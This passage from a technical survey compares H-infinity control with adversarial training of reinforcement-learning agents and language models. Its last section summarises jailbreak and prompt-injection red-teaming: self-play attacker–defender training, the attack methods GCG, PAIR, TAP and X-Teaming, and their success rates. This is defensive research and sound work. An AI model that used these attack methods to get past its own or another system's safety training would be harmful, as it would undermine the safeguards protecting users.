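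The training method adds a penalty equal to the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that any permitted ŝ can cause between the original policy and the changed one. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance to its chosen action, this divergence is the squared change in that action divided by twice the variance. A gradient search finds a bad ŝ but may miss the worst one. Convex relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler set of inequalities, gives an upper bound on the change.

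Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty with three standard algorithms in ten environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, and it greatly improved rewards under strong attacks. Simply training on attacked observations had worked much less well. They report that an earlier attempt at this raised the score under attack in Pong only from −21 to −5, on a scale that runs from −21 to 21.

A smoother policy is not always more robust, however. If the one-state plant has the memoryless feedback u = −ky and the sensor reads too low by ε, the state settles at kε/(k − 1). Lowering k from 3 to 1.5 makes the policy twice as smooth but doubles the error from 1.5ε to 3ε, because the weaker feedback barely stabilizes the otherwise unstable plant. For the stable plant x' = −x + u, the same change reduces the error from 0.75ε to 0.6ε.

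### Learned attacks and policies with memory

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons an agent may be vulnerable. Its network may respond erratically to small changes in the input, or its policy may be fragile even if the network is perfect. Smoothing the network does not directly address the second weakness, which the paper demonstrates in a small grid world with a target and several traps. The agent in this example used a table instead of a network. It reached the target easily without an adversary, but repeatedly walked into a trap when an adversary could shift its reported position by one square.

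They then used the adversary's decision problem to train attacks on simulated robots. The attacking network outputs a small change to the observation, which the algorithm trims to fit the permitted set. The attack needs no access to the agent's weights. On Ant and HalfCheetah, a strong earlier attack made the robots stop, which cut their reward to less than a tenth of normal. The learned attack made them run backwards, which made their rewards strongly negative and showed that the earlier attack had understated how much reward they could lose.

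Their defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the agent and the adversary in turn, as RARL does. An agent facing a fixed force adversary still sees the true state, so its problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, but a fixed observation adversary makes the problem partially observed, and the best action then generally depends on the history. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the agent a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. In four continuous control tasks, LSTM policies could resist attacks better than memoryless ones. ATLA beat smoothness penalties alone in a few of the tasks, and combining the two gave the best results known at the time.

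### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has often kept the memoryless policy and improved the penalty or the test. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* compares combinations of smoothness penalties and new constrained methods on simulated robots. Every agent trains for 2 million steps with two hidden layers of 64 units and no memory. Three kinds of attacker then learn to exploit it. One estimates the value of the agent's actions to choose harmful changes to its observations, and the other two train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning. Training separate attackers for every agent takes a lot of computation. The study reports the agent that does best under attack in the final comparison, and selecting agents by their test results tends to inflate their scores compared with what they would get against fresh attackers.

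An adversary can also withhold readings instead of falsifying them. *Admissable* (2026) trains agents on Hopper, Walker and Ant while sensor readings go missing, and keeps adjusting which readings disappear so that the agents practise on the harmful cases. It compares them with agents that lose readings uniformly at random, recording each agent's score in the worst case of missing readings every 5,000 steps. Adversarial training gave a better worst-case score in all three runs, and its advantage was larger in environments with more observations. On Ant, which has the most, the worst-case score after random training was catastrophic.

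Other attacks do not fit the usual small-distance limit. The survey in *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark of attacks and defences, includes attacks that change only a few observed features but can still strongly affect an agent's decisions. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, to guide the false observations.

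None of these tests rules out a stronger attacker. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) belongs to a line of work that instead computes a lower bound on the reward the agent will achieve under any permitted perturbation. Such a bound is more like the H-infinity bound, but it covers only perturbations within the set limit.

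### One budget or a limit at every step

The H-infinity controller faces an adversary that is penalized for the total energy of its disturbances to the plant and the sensors. Most of these agents instead face an adversary that can change every observation by up to ε but usually cannot disturb the plant.

Memory can also help a controller detect a corrupted sensor. Take the one-state plant with u = −3y and a sensor that always reads 1 too low. The state settles at 1.5, the sensor reads 0.5, and the control stays at −1.5. A memoryless policy receives only the reading of 0.5, so it cannot detect the error. A controller that also tracks its own inputs can infer the error from the plant model. If the plant stays still under a control of −1.5 and no disturbance acts on it, the state must be 1.5, so the sensor reads 1 too low.

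An adversary that can also push the plant makes the same record ambiguous. The sensor could be accurate, with the state at 0.5 and a steady push of 1 balancing the control. The explanation that needs the least disturbance energy is halfway between this one and sensor error alone, with a state of 1, a sensor error of −0.5 and a push of 0.5. An H-infinity estimator can weigh these explanations against each other because it counts sensor errors and pushes toward the same disturbance energy. An agent trained only against false observations, or only against forces, never has to consider the other kind of disturbance.

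Some learned methods keep track of the past. The diffusion study cites a 2024 method that combines pessimistic Q-learning with a belief about the true state, and another by Yongyuan Liang and colleagues for perturbations linked over time. Agents with world models also carry an internal state from step to step, which can serve as a learned estimator. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such agents in continuous control, notes that earlier studies mostly attacked agents without a world model, and so did not show which parts of a world model cause a failure.

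## What does protection cost in ordinary performance?

A controller designed against a worst-case adversary gives up some nominal performance, which is its performance when no adversary acts and the model is right. For linear plants, the loss is small at first but can become large as protection approaches its maximum. For learned agents, the effect on nominal performance ranges from large losses to clear gains.

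### The first steps and the last

LQR minimizes the average cost under white noise, so any other feedback gain raises that cost. For the one-state plant x' = x + u + w with unit noise, running cost x² + u² and feedback u = −kx, the average cost is (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)).

| Level γ | Feedback gain k | Worst-case gain | Average cost | Increase over LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (LQR) | 2.41 | 1.85 | 2.41 | none |
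| 2 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 2.53 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 7.01 | 1.18 | 4.17 | 73% |
| 1.05 | 22.0 | 1.05 | 11.5 | 378% |

Moving from LQR to γ = 2 lowers the worst-case gain by 16% and raises the average cost by 5%. Moving from γ = 1.2 to γ = 1.05 lowers the worst-case gain by a further 11% and nearly triples the average cost.

Subtracting the LQR cost from the formula leaves an extra cost of

(k − 2.41)²/(2(k − 1)),

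which is the squared change in the feedback gain times the average of x². When γ is large, the gain exceeds the LQR gain by about 2.06/γ², so the extra cost shrinks like 1/γ⁴. It is 0.111 at γ = 2 and only 0.006 at γ = 4. Near γ\* = 1, k grows roughly like 1/(γ − 1) and the average cost like k/2, so halving the remaining distance to γ\* roughly doubles the cost.

Full protection sacrifices less ordinary performance on some plants. The stable plant x' = −x + u + w reaches its optimal level of 0.71 with k = 1, at an average cost of 0.50, compared with 0.41 for LQR. The benefit is also smaller, because LQR already has a worst-case gain of 0.77.

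### What makes a plant expensive to protect

Lee and colleagues studied this loss with their model, which combines random noise with an adversary whose average power is limited to ε. Such a limit can normally be replaced by a penalty on the adversary's power, set here by a level γ that a search finds from ε. They proved that a single fixed γ is enough in the long run, although the right penalty might have depended on the noise that occurred.

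For the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with noise of variance 1, an adversary with average power 0.756 gives γ = 2. The table compares the resulting controller with LQR.

| Controller | Average cost without the adversary | Average cost with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| LQR (k = 0.62) | 1.62 | 6.49 |
| γ = 2 (k = 0.76) | 1.67 | 6.16 |

The robust controller's cost is 3% higher in ordinary conditions and 5% lower under attack. In absolute terms the reduction is about six times the increase, so the robust controller has a lower average cost if the adversary is present more than about 14% of the time.

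#### Bounds on the loss

For larger plants, Lee and colleagues bound the extra nominal cost from above and below. As in the one-state case, this cost depends on the squared change in the feedback gain, so they bound that change first. The adversary's best push is a fixed multiple of the next state the plant would reach without it, so the push has the same effect as changing the plant's matrices. In the one-state case, it turns x + u into 1.78(x + u) at γ = 2 and into 1.016(x + u) at γ = 10. A small change in the plant causes a small change in the Riccati solution and hence in the feedback gain. These changes shrink like 1/γ², so both bounds on the extra cost shrink like 1/γ⁴.

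If σ² is the noise variance, the upper bound is proportional to σ²/(γ⁴ν) and the lower bound to σ²η²/γ⁴. Both ν and η come from controllability gramians, matrices that measure how far an input can move the state in each direction:

- ν is the squared distance that a control signal of energy 1 can move the state in the direction that is hardest to reach.
- η is the squared distance that a disturbance of energy 1 can move the state under LQR control in the direction that is easiest to disturb.

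Protection reduces ordinary performance only slightly when the control input can easily reach every direction, but substantially when a disturbance can push the LQR loop far in some direction.

Both bounds apply only when γ is far enough above γ\*, so they cover the first steps of protection, where ordinary performance falls little, but not the last steps, where it falls much more. The lower bound also requires γ to be at least the worst-case gain of the LQR loop. The upper bound contains high powers of several plant constants, so it is more useful for comparing plants than for predicting a particular loss.

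Lee and colleagues checked the role of controllability on a plant with two states:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + ρx₂(t), x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t),

with disturbances added to both. The control reaches x₁ only through x₂, and ρ sets how strongly. As they raised ρ from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the costs of LQR and the robust controller shrank steadily. The costs themselves eventually stopped improving, because a larger ρ also passes more of the disturbance in x₂ on to x₁.

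#### The Boeing 747 comparison

They also tested four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal motion, with four states and two control inputs. These were LQR, an H-infinity controller, a mixed design and their own controller for ε = 0.5. Under ordinary Gaussian noise, LQR had the lowest cost and their controller came close. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly up and down, their controller was the best, although they had not designed it for drift. As expected, it was also the best against noise plus an adversary of power 0.5, the case they had optimized it for.

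### How strong should a learned opponent be?

In reinforcement learning, the designer sets the adversary's strength by limiting its force, choosing the probability or proportion with which its actions replace the agent's, or penalizing its disturbance. For linear plants, the Riccati test rejects a γ that makes the adversary too strong. Neural-network training has no such test, so the first sign that the adversary is too strong may be that the agent fails to learn.

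In the motorway merge described earlier, Huang and colleagues found that the agent's reward fell to its minimum even with the adversary absent, and the agent gained no robustness. They avoided this by using the weight α in the adversary's objective to balance the agent's loss against the best achievable reward.

They also propose a way to set α automatically. Let g₁ and g₂ be the directions to move the adversary's parameters to improve the first and second of these quantities. The algorithm picks the α that makes αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ as short as possible. For g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), this gives α = 0.2 and a step of (0.4, 0.8), which improves both quantities at the same rate. On the spacecraft landing task, automatic tuning performed about as well as the best hand-tuned values.

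#### A constraint on both players

Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a plant is hard to stabilize, learning to attack it is easier than learning to control it. An adversary that gets too far ahead of the agent can destabilize the system, bias the agent's training data, and even make the final policy less robust.

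Their remedy borrows the dissipation inequality from H-infinity control. In its usual form, it requires a nonnegative function V of the state that satisfies

V(next state) − V(state) ≤ γ²|w|² − |z|²

at every step. Adding up these inequalities over time gives the attenuation bound, as the function px² did for the one-state plant. Zhai and colleagues derive a stability constraint of this kind for Markov decision processes and impose it on both the agent and the adversary during training. In simulations, the method coped with stronger adversaries and made the agents more robust to changes in the environment. A policy trained in simulation also flew a real quadcopter without further training, and did better than a conventional PID controller. However, the inequality proves the bound only if it holds in every state, and training can check it only in the states it visits.

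#### A ratio in place of a fixed penalty

Lee and Lee control the adversary's strength with the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance. The adversary tries to raise the logarithm of this ratio, so a larger disturbance helps it only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance does. The ratio changes the size, but not the direction, of the agent's updates, so any extra robustness has to come from the attacks the agent encounters.

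Taken literally, the ratio has a loophole. A pendulum that starts slightly off balance incurs some cost anyway, so the adversary could make the ratio as large as it likes by hardly pushing at all. The training algorithm adds 1 to both quantities by which it divides, which removes this extreme. If C is the average estimated cost and D the average estimated squared disturbance, the adversary in effect incurs a penalty of

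γ² = (1 + C)/(1 + D)

per unit of squared disturbance. The penalty therefore adjusts itself during training, but nothing ensures that it settles at a level for which an H-infinity guarantee would hold.

### Measured losses and gains

Lee and Lee compared seven training methods on balancing a pole on a cart, with 20 training runs for each. The results columns show, in order, the nominal cost, the cost under a constant sideways force of 6 units, and the cost for the worst of 15 combinations of pole and cart mass.

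| Training method | Nominal cost | Constant force | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no disturbance | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Action-robust, probabilistic | 4.24 | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| Action-robust, noisy | 8.17 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

The two action-robust methods, in which the adversary interferes with the agent's actions, raised the nominal cost to 7 and 13 times that of ordinary training and did worse than ordinary training in both robustness tests. Tessler and colleagues had already found the probabilistic version too severe for a similar task. The ratio method roughly tripled the nominal cost and helped with altered masses but not with the constant force. Its nominal cost varied so much between runs that the difference from RARL could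 be due to chance.

The results were very different on a two-link pendulum, which is harder to balance and where a fall ends the episode with a penalty. The ratio method had a nominal cost of 0.08, compared with about 2.4 for DDPG and 0.91 for training with random forces. Under a constant force of 4, its agents fell in 8% of episodes, while agents trained with DDPG, RARL, random masses or either of the two action-robust methods fell in at least 54%.

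A robust linear controller cannot improve on LQR's nominal performance, because LQR already has the lowest possible average cost. Ordinary training of a neural network often stops well short of the best policy, so an adversary can improve nominal performance too, for example by pushing the agent into states it would otherwise rarely visit. RARL's gains of 7% and 8% on two simulated robots without disturbances are examples of such improvement. When Morimoto and Atkeson instead started from a walking trajectory that they had optimized with a model, protection required 9% more control effort.

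### Designing for the average and the worst case together

Mixed H2/H-infinity design selects the controller with the lowest average cost among those that achieve a required level γ. (H2 control is the average-case design that includes LQR.) For the continuous one-state plant, this can eliminate the loss in average performance. LQR has a worst-case gain of 1.85, so the designer can use it when the required level is 2. The standard H-infinity feedback for γ = 2 has a 5% higher average cost because it gives more protection than required.

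The saving shrinks at stricter levels. Among feedbacks of the form u = −kx, the smallest gain that achieves γ = 1.2 is 6.39. Its average cost is 3.88, compared with 4.17 for the H-infinity feedback. At γ = 1.05, the costs are 11.3 and 11.5. Hardly any controllers can achieve levels near γ\*, so most of the loss there is unavoidable.

For larger plants, the mixed problem is hard to solve exactly. Minimizing an upper bound on the average cost is easier, but with the bound that Zhang, Hu and Başar used, the result is again the H-infinity feedback when both requirements concern the same output.

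#### A game that is not zero-sum

Limebeer and colleagues turned the mixed H2/H∞ problem into a game whose players have different objectives. Mylvaganam and Astolfi extend this approach to nonlinear plants in *A Nash Game Approach to Mixed H2/H∞ Control for Input-Affine Nonlinear Systems*. The adversary still maximizes ∫(|z₁|² − γ²|w|²) dt, but the controller minimizes ∫|z₂|² dt, where z₁ and z₂ may be different outputs. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone.

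For the one-state plant with z₁ = z₂ = (x, u), the strategies are u = −kx and w = (q/γ²)x. The numbers k and q satisfy two coupled equations:

1 + k² − 2(k − 1)q + q²/γ² = 0

k² − 2(1 + q/γ²)k − 1 = 0.

The first is the bounded real lemma's condition with equality, so the solution guarantees the level γ. The second gives the LQR gain for a plant whose growth rate the adversary has raised from 1 to 1 + q/γ².

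At γ = 2, the solution is k = 3.88, with an average cost of 2.79 under white noise, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary H-infinity feedback. In the zero-sum game, the adversary's energy use lowers the controller's cost. In this game it does not, so the controller counters the adversary more strongly. The design minimizes the controller's cost under the worst disturbance, rather than under ordinary conditions.

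When the system has many states, the coupled equations may have no solution, one solution or several. Mylvaganam and Astolfi propose a heuristic that solves a related set of differential equations and accepts the result if the solution converges. For nonlinear plants, they construct approximate strategies that make the system stable near its rest point.

### Comparing the controller with one that knows the future

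H-infinity control concentrates on the disturbances that cause the highest cost, even when no controller could have done much better against them. *Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (Sabag, Lale and colleagues, 2021) compares the controller with a clairvoyant one that knows all future disturbances. Regret is the difference between their costs, and the regret-optimal controller minimizes the largest regret over all disturbances of energy at most 1. It may have a high cost where the clairvoyant controller does too, but it must do well where a low cost is possible.

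The clairvoyant controller's best action is the LQR action plus a weighted sum of future disturbances. According to *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* (2020), the regret-optimal action has the same form but uses past disturbances instead of future ones. The controller therefore needs memory, and Sabag and colleagues show that this requires as many extra state variables as the plant has. They also show that the smallest achievable regret can be computed from an LQR Riccati equation and two linear equations, without a search over γ.

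The smallest achievable regret for the discrete one-state plant is 1.37. The table also lists the largest ratio of the controller's cost to the clairvoyant cost.

| Controller | Average cost | Worst-case gain | Largest regret | Largest cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR (k = 0.62) | 1.62 | 1.90 | 2.62 | 3.6 |
| H-infinity at γ\* (k = 1) | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.80 | 10.0 |
| Regret-optimal | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 7.9 |
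| Simple feedback (k = 0.85) | 1.77 | 1.54 | 1.49 | 6.6 |

The regret-optimal controller falls between LQR and H-infinity control on both traditional measures, average cost and worst-case gain. A simple feedback gain of 0.85 matches its worst-case gain at a lower average cost, so a designer who cares only about these two measures does not need the more complicated controller.

Sabag and colleagues report that regret-optimal control generally comes close to both the best average cost and the best worst-case gain. Their results for three models from a standard collection only partly support this. The table gives each result as a multiple of the LQR result.

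| Model | Average cost, H-infinity | Average cost, regret-optimal | Worst-case gain, H-infinity | Worst-case gain, regret-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 88 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Helicopter | 120 | 66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Chemical reactor | 17 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On the aircraft, the regret-optimal controller achieves most of the possible reduction in worst-case gain while raising average cost by 17%. On the helicopter and the reactor, H-infinity control greatly worsens nominal performance, and the regret-optimal controller avoids only part of that loss. These H-infinity controllers are designed for the lowest possible worst-case gain, and a designer who accepted a slightly higher gain might lose much less nominal performance.

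#### Competitive control

In *Competitive Control*, Goel and Hassibi (2021) minimize the largest ratio of the controller's cost to the clairvoyant controller's cost, instead of the difference between them. They turn this into an ordinary H-infinity problem by using the disturbance to construct a second signal, w′, whose energy equals the clairvoyant controller's cost. Keeping the cost ratio below γ² is then the same as achieving level γ against w′ in an artificial system with twice as many states. Their method searches for the smallest workable γ. In *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control*, Sabag, Lale and Hassibi (2022) later found a direct formula for the best ratio.

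On a linear model of a Boeing 747, the competitive controller has a cost at most 1.77 times that of the clairvoyant controller. The ratio is 2.8 for LQR at every frequency, and up to 43.3 for the H-infinity controller at some frequencies. Under white noise, the competitive controller's cost was close to LQR's. Under the constant disturbance that was worst for it, its cost was the highest of all the controllers tested, but still within the 1.77 bound.

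Goel and Hassibi also tried the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, relinearizing the model at each step. The competitive controller outperformed LQR even under zero-mean Gaussian noise, for which LQR would be optimal on a linear plant. Goel and Hassibi suggest that their controller may adapt better to changing dynamics. The guarantee on the ratio does not cover this nonlinear case.

### When the disturbance is another decision-maker

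Sometimes the uncertain input comes from another controller with its own goals, such as the one driving a nearby vehicle. Treating that controller as an adversary is usually too pessimistic, but a Nash equilibrium assumes that it will follow its predicted strategy exactly. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) defines a range of designs between these two assumptions.

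Each player imagines an adversary that replaces the other players' inputs u with its own input d. The adversary incurs the penalty

s|d|² + m|d − u|².

The first term is the usual penalty on disturbance energy, with s corresponding to γ². The second penalizes departures from what the other players are expected to do. Together they favour values of d near m·u/(s + m). As m grows, the adversary has to follow the predicted strategy, and with s = 0 the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. As m falls to zero, the prediction stops mattering and the player faces an H-infinity problem, which has a solution only if s is large enough.

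In one example, two players control x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t). At the Nash equilibrium, the state shrinks by only 2% per step for most of the game, so a small error by either player can prevent it from settling. If player 1 protects itself with m = 1.2, the state shrinks by 54% per step.

Protection still worsens ordinary performance in many cases. In a network with one central node and four others, making the centre robust raised its cost from 2.45 to 4.51 when all the nodes behaved as predicted. When two of the outer nodes acted as adversaries, the robust design reduced the centre's cost from 19.7 to 9.18.

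In other cases, Velasevic and colleagues found that robustness improved nominal results. When two players steered a shared system towards a target, each did more in case the other did too little, and their combined cost fell over part of the range. In a simulated market, four firms built up capacity, and the price depended on their total capacity. Their return rose from 46.3 at m = 5 to 53.0 at m = 2, then fell to 48.5 at m = 1. Each firm cut production in case its rivals flooded the market, so total supply fell. Such gains are possible because a Nash equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the players as a group. The firms' gain may come partly at their customers' expense.

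## Does adversarial training of language models follow the same logic?

Adversarial training of language models only partly follows the logic of the H-infinity game. Developers train a model against an opponent that looks for its worst behaviour, and some have proved theorems about the equilibrium. But text has no natural counterpart to the energy of a disturbance, so nobody has bounded the harm an attack can do in proportion to its size. The training method closest to H-infinity control disturbs the numbers inside the network instead of the prompt.

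Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak, a prompt that disguises such a request, can get past this training. Retraining on known jailbreaks helps against those attacks but leaves the model open to new ones.

### An attacker, a defender and a judge

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train both players together. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles under different instructions:

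1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. A harmful request should become harder to recognize, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it.
3. A judge, which is another language model, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
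4. Reinforcement learning updates the model using the rewards from both roles.

The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmlessness of its answer and another for refusing or complying correctly. If both amounts are 1, its total reward is:

| Prompt | Answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 |
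| Harmless | Helpful | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of this reward. Without harmless prompts, the defender could win by refusing everything. The players also earn rewards that are not zero-sum. Both earn one for writing in the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the intent of the original request.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

For their theorem, Liu and colleagues simplify the reward to −1 for an unsafe answer and zero or more for a safe one. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium reward would be −1. But a defender that refuses everything gets at least 0 against any attacker. The defender would gain by switching to refusal, so their strategies would not be an equilibrium.

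"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. Liu and colleagues also state that the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that each prompt has one answer, but language models usually sample their answers at random. Suppose that, for one prompt, safe answers earn 0.5 and unsafe answers earn −1, and the defender answers unsafely 30% of the time. Its average reward is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05. If the attacker can hold the average to 0 with a different prompt, it gains nothing by sending this one, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answer.

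*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter equilibrium, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback such as a refusal always exists, the defender never gives an unsafe answer in this equilibrium, because replacing it with the fallback would raise the reward.

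This conclusion is stronger, but most of it follows from the definition, because a defender that gives the best answer to every possible prompt is already robust. The difficulty is training one. Wen and colleagues say that finding the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. They instead alternate between training two separate models, much as RARL does.

### Does a learning attacker help?

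Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first four results columns give the attack success rate on four standard test sets, which is the share of disguised harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations, which helps to keep their answers useful.

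| Safety training added | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Against fixed attacks | 12.2% | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

On three of the four test sets, self-play beat training on fixed attacks. It gave no advantage on the fourth, DAN, which consists of prompts to act as a character without rules.

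A defender that learns also leads the attacker to vary its tactics more. Against a fixed defender, the attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

A model trained on a judge's scores might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked for this with different judges and with test sets that have their own labels, and the improvements remained.

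### Changing the game

#### A price on strange prompts

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the game should not be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker instead earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

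They also penalize the attacker for moving away from the language model it started as. A prompt x costs it

β log[ρ(x)/ρ₀(x)],

where ρ(x) is the probability that the attacker now writes x and ρ₀(x) is the probability that the original model would have done so. With β = 0.1, making a prompt 1,000 times more likely costs about 0.69 units of reward. The defender has a similar penalty. If each player could choose its probabilities freely for every possible text, these penalties would give the game exactly one equilibrium. In H-infinity control, the price on disturbance energy can likewise create a saddle point.

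The penalty keeps the attacks close to readable language, and the defence works best against readable attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly refines a readable prompt, from 45% to 7%. Against GCG, which searches for unreadable strings using access to the model's weights, the rate fell from 62% to 25%. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG, at 23%.

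#### How strong should the attacker be?

Attacking is easier than controlling when a plant is hard to stabilize. With language models, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that the defender instead dominated when both players started untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. They therefore train the attacker alone before training the two in alternation.

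A larger attacker made the same 7-billion-parameter defender safer but less helpful. When the attacker grew from 7 to 14 billion parameters, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 32% to 21%, but the defender also answered fewer of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 96% to 89%.

#### Many defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play between an attacker and a defender at OpenAI, on the scale of some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker specializes in prompt injection, hiding instructions in material, such as a web page, that an AI agent reads while doing a task. It can usually alter only one search result or a few unprotected files, and it gets no reward for an attack that breaks these rules. The defender must resist the attack and finish its original task.

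The attacker trains against many defenders that are learning at the same time, so it doesn't adapt to the quirks of just one. It found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI used it to help train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

#### Variety and memory

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two faults that reinforce each other. The attacker settles on a few successful attacks, and the defender forgets how to resist older ones.

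Their method sorts attacks into 120 groups, by 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of disguise, and rewards the attacker more for attacks in neglected groups. It also stores successful attacks and reuses them against the defender. If a stored attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated chance of success is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), or ⅔ for a new entry. Each round multiplies both counts by 0.9, so older results count for less and the estimate becomes less certain. The method mostly replays attacks that seem dangerous, but it sometimes retests those with uncertain estimates.

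Late in training, the attacker's prompts covered 88% of the groups, compared with 46% for MAGIC's attacker.

### Meeting new attackers

The table shows how often attackers that took no part in training succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, as reported by Yu and colleagues.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 26% | 19% | 13% | 12% |
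| GCG | 44% | 23% | 11% | 10% |
| PAIR | 44% | 32% | 25% | 18% |
| TAP (tree search over prompts) | 64% | 40% | 36% | 33% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (combines strategies) | 75% | 67% | 55% | 43% |
| X-Teaming (several turns) | 95% | 90% | 85% | 79% |

Each method improved on the one to its left against every attacker, but the last two attacks still succeeded often. X-Teaming counts as successful if any of ten strategies works, which raises its success rate. When each strategy is counted separately, DACE reduced the rate from 51% to 38%.

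On the same set of harmful requests, DACE's own attackers succeeded only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time against the defender from the same round. As with robots, these rates are a lower bound on the damage a better attacker could do.

Results for other kinds of defence are similar. *CoDeL* (2026) trains a defender against prompt injection. Two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence succeeded against it 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, with no retraining of the defender. The first set succeeded 18.9% of the time against the best competing defence. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a separate guard to detect unsafe content. As the pool of attack strategies in training grew from 50 to 200, the success rate of unfamiliar families of attack fell from 54% to 26%. With a fixed attacker, the rate ended at 49%.

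### Disturbing the network instead of the prompt

Searching for a bad prompt is slow because text changes only in whole tokens. But the network converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by any amount. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attack these numbers directly, which takes orders of magnitude less computation. Their method, CAT, trains the model both to resist these attacks and on ordinary data, to keep it useful. The resistance carried over to attacks made of real tokens.

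Sheshadri and colleagues, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), disturb the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. In simplified form, the training problem is

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, h for the activations and δ for the disturbance. The loss L is high when the model tends towards the harmful answer. Since ‖δ‖ is the square root of a sum of squares, the limit works like the energy budget in the hard-constrained game.

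The search for δ takes steps in the direction that increases the loss and, whenever the disturbance is larger than ε, scales it down to size ε. With ε = 1, a disturbance of (3, 4), whose size is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

#### Where this leaves real prompts

A budget on δ does not correspond neatly to a set of prompts. The disturbed embeddings generally match no real tokens, as *MixAT* (2025) points out, so the adversary can make changes that no user could. It may also miss an ordinary rewording whose embeddings lie far from the original. *MixAT* adds attacks written in text to the training.

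Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that simple changes such as past-tense rewording and translation still get past adversarially trained models. They start from harmful answers and use a second language model that can fill in missing text to generate prompts likely to produce those answers. During training, they attack the embeddings of these prompts with the limit ε set to infinity, restricting the adversary only by the number of search steps. This removes the explicit budget that made the method resemble H-infinity control.

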